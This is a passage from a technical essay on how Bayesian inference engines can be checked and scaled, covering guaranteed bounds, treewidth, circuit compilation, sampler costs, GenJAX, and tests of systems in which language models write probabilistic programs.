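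Perfect sampling would not stop too early in the town, because some copies start in B and the run cannot finish until they merge with those in A, which takes hundreds of thousands of steps. Following every copy is infeasible in a large model, so perfect sampling is practical mainly where the states can be ranked and each step preserves the ranking. The engine then has to follow only the highest and lowest copies. An operator who abandons slow runs loses the guarantee, because the runs that finish quickly may favour some states.

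An inference engine can compute guaranteed bounds by working over whole ranges of values instead of drawing random samples. Beutner, Ong and Zaiser developed such a method in 2022 for probabilistic programs with continuous choices and recursion. The engine divides the possible random choices into boxes, calculates the lowest and highest score the program could have in each box, and adds up the results. For example, if the water sensor's false-alarm rate is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.08, the engine divides that range into smaller intervals and calculates the lowest and highest score in each.

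| Boxes for the false-alarm rate | Guaranteed range for the probability of contamination after a positive reading |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.107 to 0.324 |
| 6 | 0.149 to 0.176 |
| 60 | 0.160 to 0.162 |

The exact answer, 0.161, is inside every range. If the engine has not examined a mode closely, the range stays wide, so the method can be uninformative but not wrong, provided the code is correct. The obstacle is the number of boxes, which reaches about 778 million with five such unknowns and 60 intervals for each. Later work by Zaiser, Murawski and Ong extends guaranteed bounds to discrete programs with loops, where the engine must also bound the probability of all the iterations it has not run.

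### Is an inference easier to verify than to create?

Worden claims that verifying a Bayesian inference is easier than creating one, just as checking a proof is easier than finding it. If so, a neural network could suggest answers and conventional software could reject the wrong ones. He proposes verifying an inference by Monte Carlo integration, repeated with different substitutions of variables as a cross-check. He says the integration's accuracy improves with computation "in an understood way".

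Checking a formal proof takes time roughly proportional to its length. The corresponding problem for posteriors, deciding whether a probability in a Bayesian network exceeds a given threshold, is PP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class PP. PP contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can answer correctly more than half the time, though the margin may be too small to detect with any feasible number of repetitions.

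Worden's comparison with proofs does not hold for posterior probabilities in general. The hardness proofs use networks that encode a logical formula and set its variables by coin flips. If the formula has 40 variables, one combination of values that makes it true proves that the probability that it is true is above zero, and anyone can check that combination quickly. Proving that the probability is above 0.5 means showing that more than half of about 1.1 trillion combinations make the formula true. No known method gives a short proof for every such formula. If short proofs always existed, PP would equal NP, which complexity theorists doubt.

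His method works when the answer is far from the threshold and the evidence isn't rare. If 60% of the combinations make the formula true, 1,000 random ones are almost certainly enough to tell that the share is above half. But with a poor proposal, the computed accuracy can be wrong. The collapsed network usually proposes only "absent", so all the weights are identical and the estimated error is zero. Worden's cross-check would expose this only if at least one substitution reached the missing states, as guesses from the prior would.

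A failed inference run can sometimes be detected, because scoring a state is usually much easier than finding one with a high score. If a network proposes a leaking pipe as an explanation and every chain has missed it, the engine can score that explanation, and a high score shows that the run was incomplete. Summing the scores of the harmful states found so far also gives a lower bound on the joint probability of the harm and the evidence. But a guardrail should permit an action only if the probability of harm is below a threshold, and showing that requires accounting for the harmful states that haven't been found.

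### Which checks suit a learned network

A learned inference network can undergo the tests that use simulated cases, but not those that depend on the theory of Markov chains.

| Check | Does it apply to a learned inference network? |
|---|---|
| R-hat, ESS and divergences | No, because there is no chain. Users can compare separately trained networks, which may share an error |
| SBC, ordinary or on the real evidence | Yes, if there is a world model to simulate from |
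| Bidirectional Monte Carlo | Yes, if the network reports the probability of each guess and the world model can score it |
| Coupled chains and perfect sampling | No, unless the network only supplies proposals for a chain |
| Guaranteed bounds | They can check a network's answer if the world model is small |

SBC takes much less compute for networks, because a trained network processes each simulated case almost immediately. Modrák and colleagues list several published uses of SBC on neural approximations. In their third case study, Säilynoja and colleagues apply their version to a network for a neuroscience model and report negligible extra computation. They say amortised inference previously had no practical checking tools.

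The 2026 version of Scientist AI would be harder to test because it has no separate world model to simulate from. A test on the Predictor's own simulations would show only whether the Predictor is self-consistent.

Rare errors are hard to detect even when a separate world model exists. Suppose a network is badly overconfident on one query in 10,000. A million simulated cases would contain about 100 of these queries. If an engineer sorted the million ranks into 100 bins, each bin would hold about 10,000, give or take about 100 by chance. Even if all 100 errors fell into one bin, they would be hard to tell from noise. To find them, the engineer would have to know which queries to examine separately.

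## How far explicit inference scales

Simulation-based calibration, coupled chains and guaranteed bounds all require far more computation than a single query, so they are practical only when inference is fast. The amount of computation inference needs depends less on how many unknowns a world model has than on how those unknowns influence one another.

### Exact inference and treewidth

Suppose a water company monitors 100 stations along one pipe, and the water at each is either contaminated or clean. Enumeration would have to go through 2^100 combinations, about 1.3 × 10^30. But if the water at each station depends directly only on the water at the station before it, an engine can instead use variable elimination, which removes one unknown at a time.

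1. Pick an unknown and multiply together all the tables that mention it.
2. Add up the products over the unknown's possible values. This leaves a new table that mentions only its neighbours.
3. Replace the old tables with the new one and move on to the next unknown.

Suppose station 1 has a 0.01 probability of contamination, and station 2 has a probability of 0.9 if station 1 is contaminated and 0.02 if it is clean. The engine calculates the probability of contamination at station 2 as 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.029, and the probability of clean water there as 0.971. It does not use station 1 again. Each station takes four multiplications, so the whole pipe takes about 400.

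Now suppose the stations form a 10 by 10 grid and each one affects its neighbours. An engine that sweeps across the grid must, at each step, keep a probability for every combination of states of the 10 stations on the boundary between the part it has finished and the part it hasn't. Adding the next station makes a table of 2^11 = 2,048 entries, so a hundred such steps take about 205,000 operations.

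Treewidth measures this difference. It is the largest number of neighbours any unknown has when the engine removes it, counting links created by earlier removals and using the removal order that makes this number smallest. With n yes-or-no unknowns and treewidth w, the work is roughly n × 2^(w+1).

| Method for 100 yes-or-no unknowns | Treewidth | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Variable elimination on a chain | 1 | 400 |
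| Variable elimination on a 10 by 10 grid | 10 | 205,000 |
| Full enumeration | ignored | 1.3 × 10^30 |

Inference on a chain of a million stations would take about four million operations. A 30 by 30 grid takes about 1.9 trillion, which a modern graphics processor can manage if it has enough memory for a table of two billion entries. A 60 by 60 grid takes about 8 × 10^21, which would take about 260 years at a trillion operations per second.

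Treewidth also rises when one unknown has many direct causes. If the probability of some harm depends on 40 yes-or-no factors in an arbitrary way, the treewidth is at least 40 and a single table has about two trillion entries. Modellers usually avoid this by assuming a simple rule for how the causes combine, which speeds up inference but adds an assumption to the world model.

### Circuits, and where they blow up

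Variable elimination has to start again whenever the probabilities change. Knowledge compilation, which DeepProbLog uses, avoids this by saving the calculation as a circuit. If the probability of a burglary in the alarm example rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the engine replaces 0.9 with 0.7 in 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) and gets 0.22 without going through the logic again. Running the circuit backwards computes how sensitive the answer is to each input, which is needed to train a neural network. If compilation takes an hour and each evaluation a millisecond, a million queries add about 17 minutes.

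Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but Marra and colleagues note that in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the formula. *EM-NeSy* (2026), a paper on training such systems, adds that compiling the formula into a circuit sometimes fails to finish in reasonable time even where other exact methods would work.

*XLOG* (2026) describes an engine that compiles on the graphics processor and certifies the finished circuit before using it. Certification guards against compiler bugs but doesn't make the circuit smaller.

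The growth comes from combining rules. A compiler can build one small circuit per rule and multiply the circuits together. If each circuit tracks r cases, the product of m circuits may need to track r^m. Sudoku is hard because its rules overlap so much. A 9 by 9 board has 810 rules of the form "these two cells differ". A computer can easily find one solution to a puzzle, but a probability query has to sum over every valid board. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (Badreddine, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports how far exact compilers get.

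| Board | Number of valid boards | Exact compilation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 288 | Works |
| 6 by 6 | 28,200,960 | Works only with the most permissive compilers, such as d4 |
| 9 by 9 | about 6.67 × 10^21 | No compiler known to Badreddine and colleagues |

Adding two long numbers is much easier than solving a Sudoku, even when it involves more digits, because neighbouring positions share only a carry. The dependencies nearly form a chain, and exact circuits handled addition efficiently as the numbers grew.

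When exact compilation fails, many systems treat the rules as independent and multiply their probabilities. Two random Sudoku digits differ with probability 8/9, so the estimated share of valid boards is (8/9)^810. That implies about 7 × 10^35 valid boards, roughly 100 trillion times too many. Badreddine and colleagues encoded the rules differently and got an estimate close to zero.

Their own method, APRICOT, keeps the dependencies but compresses the circuits after each multiplication. If the total compression error, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors over all boards, is at most ε, the resulting probability is within ε of the true value. On arithmetic and image tasks too large for their exact compiler, APRICOT's estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than those that assumed independence. On the 9 by 9 board, though, some heavily compressed circuits gave nearly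 the right number of valid boards but failed to tell valid boards from invalid ones, so checking only the total would have missed the failure.

Some approximate systems are much larger. Marra and colleagues cite work on protein design that trains on samples of several thousand interacting amino acids. It uses a pseudo-likelihood, which scores each unknown given all the others, avoiding a sum over every combination of their values. This reduces the computation needed for training, but not for arbitrary queries to the trained model.

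### What sampling costs

The computation needed for an MCMC answer is the computation per step times the total number of steps. Each chain needs some steps to reach the posterior, then more for each independent draw. Suppose a chain takes 10,000 steps to reach the posterior and 100 steps per independent draw. One chain then needs 110,000 steps for 1,000 draws. If 1,000 parallel chains supply one draw each, every chain needs only 10,100 steps, so the answer arrives about 11 times sooner but takes about 92 times as much total computation.

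Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, showed how large these factors can get. In a Bayesian neural network, the unknowns are the network's weights and the evidence is the training data. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's TPUv3 chips. For a small image classifier, each draw took 70,248 steps, and each step required a pass through all 40,960 training images. Three chains of 290 draws come to about 61 million passes, enough to train about 120,000 networks at 500 passes each.

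The steps had to be tiny. The engine accepted 72% of proposals with a step size of 0.00001 and 22% with a step size ten times larger. Izmailov and colleagues presented the method as a scientific instrument, not a practical way to run a network.

Their results also bear on which answers people can trust. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images but very large for some of the weights, so the chains mostly agreed on the predictions while sampling different regions of weight space. The sampled networks beat conventional training on ordinary test images. They did worse than a single conventionally trained network on heavily corrupted images, because careful inference did not make up for a world model that was wrong about those images.

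Later samplers reduce computation by relaxing mathematical guarantees. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, explain that the accept-or-reject test forces the steps to shrink as the number of unknowns grows, because the energy error rises with the number of unknowns and the acceptance rate falls exponentially with the square of that error. They dropped the test and controlled the error through the step size instead. They also trained several networks in the ordinary way and started a chain from each, so the chains didn't need a long search for good regions. Each chain takes a fixed 60,000 steps with two gradient calculations per step, so users know the amount of computation in advance. The method was up to ten times faster than earlier ones based on a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with predictions at least as good.

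Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, computed each step from a small random batch instead of all the data. They proved that if the resulting noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the chain settles on the wrong distribution, and running it for longer doesn't help. On a curved ten-dimensional test distribution, their measure of bias was 0.0003 with exact gradients and 0.265 with correlated noise. Rescaling the gradients to even out the noise reduced the bias to 0.070.

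People can still read these algorithms. But the detailed-balance proof for Metropolis-Hastings depends on the accept-or-reject test, so it does not apply to samplers that omit the test. For large networks, supporters of fixed engines must therefore choose between a proven algorithm that usually takes too much compute and a faster one with a bias they have to estimate.

### GenJAX

Where the world model is an explicit program, parallel hardware has helped a great deal. GenJAX, which Becker and colleagues published in January 2026, runs probabilistic programs on graphics processors. Its inference algorithms use a few standard operations, of which two do most of the work:

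- `simulate` runs a program and returns the trace of its random choices, together with the trace's probability.
- `assess` takes a trace and returns its probability under a program.

Importance sampling needs little else. `simulate` draws a guess and gives its proposal probability, and `assess` gives its score under the world model.

A programmer writes the code for one guess, and the compiler vectorises it, turning it into a version that handles many guesses at once. Becker and colleagues proved that the vectorised version of a random program gives the same distribution as separate independent runs. They also proved that a model with many data points can be simulated or scored point by point in parallel, as long as the engine multiplies the resulting probabilities. The proofs cover a small formal language that captures the main ideas of GenJAX, not the Python code itself.

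The implementation has to keep the guesses independent, as they are in the proof. If the compiler fixed the random numbers before vectorising, every copy would draw the same ones, and all 100,000 guesses would be identical. GenJAX therefore vectorises first and assigns random numbers afterwards.

GenJAX is more convenient than hand-written code and nearly as fast on a small problem. Inferring a coin's bias from 50 flips with 2,000 guesses took 0.106 milliseconds in GenJAX, 0.105 in hand-written code and 0.151 in NumPyro, a popular alternative. Becker and colleagues also compared six systems on fitting a curve. With 10,000 guesses, the slowest took about 8,000 times as long as the fastest. With a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain of length 1,000, the ratio was only 26, partly because the steps of a chain have to run one after another.

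The largest demonstration runs Conway's Game of Life backwards. Each cell in the game lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The engine infers the previous board from an observed one, under a model in which each observed cell has a small chance of being wrong. Variable elimination is infeasible because a board of 1,024 by 1,024 cells has a treewidth of at least 1,024. But a cell's previous state depends only on nearby cells, so the engine can divide the board into groups whose members don't affect one another and update a whole group at once by Gibbs sampling.

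One sweep over a board of up to 512 by 512 cells takes milliseconds. A complete run on a larger board of just over a million cells took 500 sweeps and about 2.8 seconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. When Becker and colleagues played the inferred board forward one step, the result matched the target in about 93% of cells.

That is impressive for a model with a million unknowns, but it measures how well one inferred board reproduces the observation, not how close the chain came to the posterior. The 7% of mismatches could come from an unfinished run or from a target that no board produces exactly, since some Game of Life patterns have no predecessor. Many different boards can also lead to the same next one, so a good match is little evidence that the engine's probability for any particular earlier cell is right.

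### Who writes the algorithm

The speed depended on someone noticing that cells far apart can be updated at the same time. GenJAX leaves such decisions to its users, an approach called programmable inference. In another test, Becker and colleagues wrote three versions of sequential Monte Carlo to estimate a robot's position from distance measurements. Two used 200 particles each and took about 51 and 135 milliseconds. The third used five particles but chose each proposal by scoring a grid of nearby positions. It took 2.4 milliseconds and was the most accurate.

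As in the curve-fitting example with outliers, a good result depended on an algorithm written for the problem, which weakens the claim that one fixed algorithm serves every question. `simulate` and `assess` stay the same across models, but the code that combines them changes, so an auditor would have to check it for each new model. For example, if a programmer put two interacting Game of Life cells in the same group, each would be redrawn using the other's old value, and the sweep would no longer leave the posterior unchanged. The vectorisation proof would still hold, because the compiler would have correctly vectorised a faulty algorithm. An engine that always used the same general-purpose method would avoid this risk but would often be too slow.

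Two MIT theses from the same research group increase speed further. *Probabilistic Programming with Low-Level, High-Performance GPU Programmable Inference* (Chung, 2025) describes a system that lets users write parts of a model directly in the graphics processor's own language. It reports speeds up to 5.7 times those of systems built on JAX, the library beneath GenJAX. *Probabilistic Programming over Heterogeneous Language and Hardware Targets* (Rojas Collins, 2025) combines ordinary and graphics processors in one program, which solved in seconds a clustering problem that took over an hour in Gen, an older system. Both approaches require users to make more choices about how each model runs.

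### Special hardware

ProbComp claims that the low-precision random hardware MIT has been developing since 2008 "can be 100 – 10,000x more power efficient" for probabilistic programs. It did not state in its announcement which chips, programs or baselines it compared.

Even a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency, the top of that range, would help some models far more than others. If the energy needed grows in proportion to the size of the model, as it does for a Gibbs sweep over the Game of Life, the gain would allow a board with 10,000 times as many cells for the same energy per sweep. If the energy doubles with each unit of treewidth, the gain would add only about 13 units, which takes a 30 by 30 grid to roughly 42 by 42. For importance sampling, it would make up for about 9 more nats of divergence between the proposal and the posterior.

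### World models written in sentences

Scientist AI is meant to reason about statements in natural language, such as "the valve is open" or "this user intends to make a toxin". With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible strings of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but there is no list of the meaningful ones for an engine to work through, and nobody knows in advance which statements influence which others.

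Suppose a system somehow narrows a question down to 1,000 relevant statements, and a neural network gives the probability of each one given those before it. To redraw one statement, the engine has to recompute the probability of every later one, because any of them might depend on it. A sweep that redraws all 1,000 takes about 500,000 network evaluations. At 10 milliseconds each, one sweep would take about 83 minutes and 500 sweeps about 29 days. The Game of Life engine ran 500 sweeps in under three seconds on a problem with a thousand times as many unknowns.

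With enough hardware, running the evaluations for each redraw in parallel would cut a sweep to about 10 seconds. Alternatively, if each statement directly affected only 10 others and the engine knew which, a sweep would take 11,000 evaluations, or just under two minutes on one machine. The rules of the Game of Life specify which cells directly affect each other, but for sentences, a person or a trained model would have to identify these connections.

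Sentences also overlap in meaning, which makes chains mix poorly. If the world model holds both "the valve is open" and "the valve is shut", a chain that changes one statement at a time must pass through an improbable state, where both are true or both are false, to switch between them. A programmer could add moves that flip such pairs together, but would first have to find every pair.

These figures support Bengio and his co-authors' judgement that MCMC is too slow for a world model of this kind, though not for large models with known, local structure. Wong and colleagues' system avoids the problem by having a language model write a small program for each question. Explicit inference can easily handle a program with a few dozen unknowns, but by then the language model has already decided which unknowns matter.

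## How systems of this kind perform in tests

When a language model writes a program and a fixed engine runs it, a wrong answer can come from the program or from the engine. Researchers can tell which by also running the engine on a program they know to be correct. If the engine does well on that program and badly on the generated one, the error is in the generated program. Tests of whole systems differ in how far they allow this comparison, and nearly all used language models now far behind the frontier.

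### Programs written for sports stories

Wong and colleagues call their pipeline a Model Synthesis Architecture. Each program it produces has three parts. The background defines random quantities, such as an athlete's strength and effort, and how they decide a match. The conditions encode what the story reports, and the queries name the quantities to infer. From "In the first race, Fey and Ollie lost to Lane and Jamie", the language model writes the condition that the function `lost` is true of those two teams in race 1. It defines `lost` only later, when it writes the background as code.

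Most of the selection is among descriptions of the background. The language model writes eight of these in English, scores them and keeps the best. It writes only one translation of the story and one program.

One published program shows how many assumptions can come from the language model. A participant had added the detail that Kay beat Avery in the first tug-of-war match but pulled a shoulder muscle, which limited Kay's pulling afterwards. The program gives every athlete a 5% chance of such an injury in each match and cuts an injured athlete's strength to 70%, though neither number is in the story. The accompanying English description limits the effect to later matches, but the program checks for the injury with a helper function called `any_previous_time_inclusive`, whose name suggests that it counts the current match too. If it does, the program treats Kay as injured while beating Avery,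 and even correct inference would carry this mistake into the results. With equal effort, Kay would then have to be at least 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43, times as strong as Avery, whereas the story implies only that Kay was stronger.

Wong and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, 78 people judged stories from a set of 18 about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, with detailed explanations of how athletes' traits affect results. In the second, 80 people judged matching stories with much shorter explanations. In the third, 20 people judged nine stories, each with an extra detail from another participant, such as an injury or an energy drink. Each story came with three questions about a lasting trait such as strength, three about something that varies between matches, such as effort, and two about who would win a new match. People gave five answers to each question, which also showed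 how unsure they were.

The same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, also answered the questions without writing a program, either directly or after reasoning in words. For the first two experiments, Wong and colleagues also ran hand-written programs through the engine.

The generated programs generally agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. They matched people better than the language model's own answers did. The gap was widest in the third experiment, and it was wider for canoe racing than for tug-of-war. Other researchers have written about tug-of-war, so it may be in the training data. There was little difference for biathlon. The language model on its own tended to overreact to upsets. In one story, an athlete's teams kept losing but won once, and the model rated that athlete as particularly strong.

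The inference engine accounts for little of the remaining disagreement between the models and people. It drew 1,000 independent posterior samples from each program, or 500 in the third experiment. By the Hoeffding bound, an average of 1,000 samples on a scale from 0 to 100 is within about 4 points of the exact value at 95% confidence, and an average of 500 is within about 6. Larger disagreements must come from the programs or from errors in the human judgments.

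That second possibility limits what the experiments show about reliability. Six of the eight questions concern hidden quantities, and because the athletes are fictional, even the new matches have no real outcomes to check against. A system with a perfect score would also reproduce any mistakes people make.

The experiments did test new question types, but only narrowly. When the language model wrote a tug-of-war program, its prompt contained examples only from the other sports, but all three sports have the same general structure, with one lasting trait and one that varies. When the third experiment required something new, the programs often got the timing of events such as Kay's injury wrong until Wong and colleagues supplied functions for reasoning about time.

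They expect newer reasoning models to get better both at answering such questions directly and at writing programs, and they don't say which improvement will be larger. The results in *From Prompts to Posteriors* support the expectation about direct answers, at least for posteriors that have a formula.

### Programs that pass statistical checks

Michael Li, Emily Fox and Noah Goodman built an earlier system for automated model discovery in 2024. According to Kanda and colleagues, one instance of GPT-4 proposes a statistical program for a data set and a second criticises it. Kanda and colleagues' own system, RefineStat, uses a single small model with at most 8 billion parameters and relies on fixed checks instead of a critic.

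1. The language model writes the prior and then the likelihood. After each statement, software checks six things, including whether the distribution exists, whether its parameters have the right names and whether their values are allowed. The language model rewrites any statement that fails.
2. An engine runs four chains on the finished program.
3. The software applies seven checks. Five concern the sampler, including R-hat and divergences, and two concern whether a predictive score is usable.
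4. If fewer than five checks pass, the language model rewrites the likelihood. After two such rewrites it starts rewriting the prior.
5. Once the system has four accepted programs or has used up its budget of attempts, it returns the one with the best predictive score.

The predictive score is the sum, over all observations, of the log probability density that the program gives each observation after learning from the others, and a higher score is better.

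When the small models wrote programs without any checks, only 10% or 11% of them ran. Checking grammar alone raised the share to 21%, and RefineStat raised it to between 45% and 50%. The table compares RefineStat's predictive scores, using a 7-billion-parameter model, with those of expert programs, the GPT-4 system and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025.

| Data set | Expert | RefineStat | GPT-4 system | o3 |
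|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching effects in eight schools | −30.7 | −30.7 | −30.4 | −30.7 |
| Ages and lengths of 27 dugongs (sea cows) | 22.4 | 8.4 | 23.4 | 22.8 |
| Falcon numbers over 40 years | −112.6 | −114.3 | −173.1 | −133.3 |
| Infant heart surgery in 12 hospitals | −39.7 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −38.7 |
| Simulated counts | −26.5 | −23.4 | not tested | −35.0 |

On the dugong data, RefineStat's programs passed all seven checks, with R-hat at 1.00 and no divergences, yet scored 14 points below the expert program. Averaged over the 27 animals, the expert program gave each held-out measurement about 1.7 times the probability density. It appears that the engine computed the posterior correctly and the lower score came from a worse model.

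The checks catch failures of the engine. On the simulated counts, an unchecked program from Llama-3-8B scored −21.6, far better than the −152.3 from RefineStat with the same language model. But the unchecked program's chains had an R-hat of 4.13 and more than 1,600 divergences, so its score was meaningless. The threshold is lenient, though. The RefineStat programs that matched the expert on the eight schools passed only five checks on average, with 102 divergences and an effective sample size of 219, about half the required 400.

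Kanda and colleagues give the example of a language model that supplies a variance where the software expects a standard deviation. A squared standard deviation is still a positive number, so this mistake would pass all six checks on the code, and the chains could still converge. In the eight-schools data, where the standard errors run from 9 to 18, the mistake would lower the predictive score from about −31 to between −47 and −48. RefineStat would therefore reject the program if it had also found a correct one.

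Other mistakes can raise the score. To show the range of structures the search can reach, Kanda and colleagues print three programs it generated for the same yearly data, which contain two series, C and N. One program predicts C with a formula that includes C. If two of its parameters are 0 and the third is 1, the formula reproduces each observation almost exactly. Leaving out an observation doesn't prevent this, because the formula still contains its value. Another program predicts N instead of C, so its score isn't comparable with the others. They do not report whether these programs passed the seven checks, but a person who knows what the data mean could find both problems by reading a few lines of code.

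With a different software library, RefineStat averaged −76 on the falcon data, above the expert's −113, with a standard deviation of 122 between runs. The higher average could reflect a better model or a mistake of this kind, and the paper does not give the winning programs' formulas.

Even a correct predictive score doesn't settle questions about hidden quantities, such as whether coaching worked better in some of the eight schools than in others. The expert program lets the effects differ and scores −30.7. A program that assumes exactly the same effect in every school, and starts with no preference about its size, would score about −30.6. These scores are too close to separate the two programs, but the second program rules out any difference between schools in advance.

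These data sets are also a weak test of new question types, because most are standard teaching examples that a language model may have memorised. Kanda and colleagues removed the names and descriptions and ran RefineStat again with Llama-3-8B. The dugong score fell from 8.4 to −0.2, and the score on the simulated counts rose from −152 to −21. Both changes are smaller than the standard deviation across the original runs, so the results don't show whether the model had memorised the examples.

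### Game rules inferred from play and advice

In a third kind of system, the engine searches for the program itself. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built an agent that learns video games made of coloured squares. Each candidate program states what every colour does, what happens in collisions, and how to win or lose. With five kinds of object there are more than 10^20 candidates. The prior favours programs with fewer rules. The likelihood has two parts:

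- The engine replays the agent's moves in the candidate game 20 times and counts how often the events that the agent saw occur.
- If an earlier player has left advice, Llama-3.1-70B estimates how probable that message would be from someone who believed the candidate rules. "Avoid yellow" is more probable if yellow kills the player.

The engine keeps 20 candidates, resamples them in proportion to their probability, and proposes changes to one rule at a time. These proposals give equal weight to a fixed distribution and the language model's interpretation of the advice.

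Colas and colleagues compared the agent with 120 people on ten games. The median participant solved nine games within ten lives, and the agent solved all ten. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent solved no level in that time. Llama-3.1-70B, playing directly with a scratchpad and step-by-step reasoning, never solved more than one level per game and in seven games often solved none. An agent that knew the true rules and used the same planner solved most games in its first life, which suggests that the original agent lost lives mostly because it was still learning the rules.

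Advice from earlier players cut the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. But 11% of the messages contained errors. In one game, a message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the agent who received it both avoided green blocks for three episodes, while other players touched them five times on average, so neither saw the evidence that would have corrected the belief. A guardrail that blocks an action prevents a system from gathering evidence in the same way.

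The engine's rule for accepting changes is also questionable. In the main text, the probability of accepting a changed rule depends only on the ratio of the new and old rules' posterior probabilities. The Metropolis-Hastings ratio would also correct for how often the engine proposes each rule. Without that correction, advice counts twice, as evidence and through the proposals. If two rules were equally probable but advice made the engine propose one of them three times as often, a long run would spend 75% of its time at that rule instead of 50%. This may matter little for playing games, and removing the language model's proposals made the agent learn more slowly. It would matter more to someone relying on the probabilities themselves.

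The agent also had an advantage that is rare in real problems, because Colas and colleagues took the games from a suite written in the same rule language that the agent searches. A correct program was therefore always among its candidates, which was not guaranteed for the sports stories or the statistical data sets.

### A test from October 2026

*Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm that places objects where they may tip over or slide. The system predicts the outcome of each placement with a physics engine. Because nobody knows an object's exact mass or friction, it samples four sets of plausible values and picks a nearby position where few of the simulations end in collapse. A different physics simulator then scored the result. The table gives failure rates over 360 tipping and 179 sliding trials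 per method.

| How the robot chose the position | Tipping | Sliding |
|---|---|---|
| Used the requested position | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| One best estimate of each physical property | 25.8% | 16.2% |
| Four sampled sets of properties | 18.3% | 11.7% |
| Shape and landing error, without friction | 0.3% | 32.9% |

Separate tests without the arm compared more computation with a better world model. Going from 4 samples to 16 cut tipping failures from 36.2% to 15.3%. In a version of the test that included errors in where the object lands, adding those errors to the world model cut tipping failures from 38.5% to 0.5% with only 4 samples. Part of this second gain came from added caution, because a plain 10-millimetre safety margin around predicted collapses, with no sampling, did nearly as well on tipping. No such margin helped with sliding, where only sampling the friction did.

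Sampling helped even when the world model was wrong. When the true friction was 0.42 and the system assumed an average of 0.60, the advantage of four samples over one best estimate grew to 18.9 percentage points on sliding, because some samples had low friction.

This tests only part of the full design. In the complete system, the vision-language model Qwen 3 estimates the physical properties from a picture, but Hu and colleagues used fixed values instead to keep the comparison controlled. They also describe how the system could update its beliefs after seeing an outcome, but have not implemented it, so the engine only simulated forwards and never computed a posterior.

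### Calibration and auditing

A system is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. None of these four studies measured calibration, although Kanda and colleagues' predictive score partly depends on it.

| Study | Language model | Compared with | New kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | Human judgments | A sport missing from the prompt, with a similar structure |
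| Kanda and colleagues | Models of up to 8 billion parameters | Held-out observations | Five data sets, mostly standard examples |
| Colas and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | Progress in games | Ten games in one rule language |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen 3, replaced by fixed values | Simulated collapses | Friction that differed from the assumed value |

Wong and colleagues' materials would also allow a test of answers about hidden quantities. An experimenter could simulate athletes and results with one of the hand-written programs, turn the results into a story with the existing templates, and compare the pipeline's answers with the simulated strengths and efforts. If the answers were badly calibrated, running the hand-written program on the same stories would show whether the engine caused the problem. The test would still assume that the hand-written program describes the sport correctly.

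The studies contain less evidence about auditing, even though readability is one of the main reasons for putting a world model into code. Wong and colleagues read some of the generated programs and found mistakes, such as a program that omitted the average its English description called for. They do not report how often such mistakes occurred or how long it took to find them. The players in Colas and colleagues' experiment learned faster with advice that the agent generated from its inferred rules, so people can use a summary of such a program. However, the players were not asked to find errors in a program.

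Hu and colleagues came closest to testing whether people benefit from seeing a system's reasoning. Eight people stacked objects with and without a heat map of predicted stability. They succeeded in 19 of 24 attempts with the map and 17 of 24 without it. The system also nudged objects towards safer positions when the map was on, so the small difference can't be attributed to seeing the map. The map also showed only the predictions, not the assumptions behind them.

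A direct test would plant errors in generated programs, such as a variance in place of a standard deviation, and count how many of them reviewers find. None of the four studies did this. The printed examples suggest that some errors would be much easier to find than others. A formula that predicts C from C is easy to spot, but no reader can tell from the code whether an injured athlete pulls at 70% of full strength.

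### Agent Bayes

Sandia National Laboratories in the United States is running a larger test. Its Agent Bayes project aims to automate the Bayesian analysis that a scientist and a statistician usually do together (Rock-Torcivia, *Inside the Genesis Mission's first cohort*, 1 September 2026). Tommie Catanach, one of the project's lead investigators, said that probabilistic programming already automates part of this work but still takes a lot of expertise. *Scaling Bayesian inference for generative models via probabilistic programming*, a 2025 MIT thesis by Loula Guimarães de Campos, has a similar goal for data science and includes models of tables that scale to hundreds of millions of rows.

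Rock-Torcivia reports no results yet for Agent Bayes, which is in the first group of projects in the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. Each project receives $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and can then apply for a second phase worth $6 million to $15 million. To advance, Catanach said, her team must show that Agent Bayes does better than a naive use of AI or the default settings of a probabilistic programming language. That comparison could show whether combining the two helps enough on real scientific problems to justify the effort. Catanach, who is used to three-year projects, expects it to be hard to produce results in nine months.
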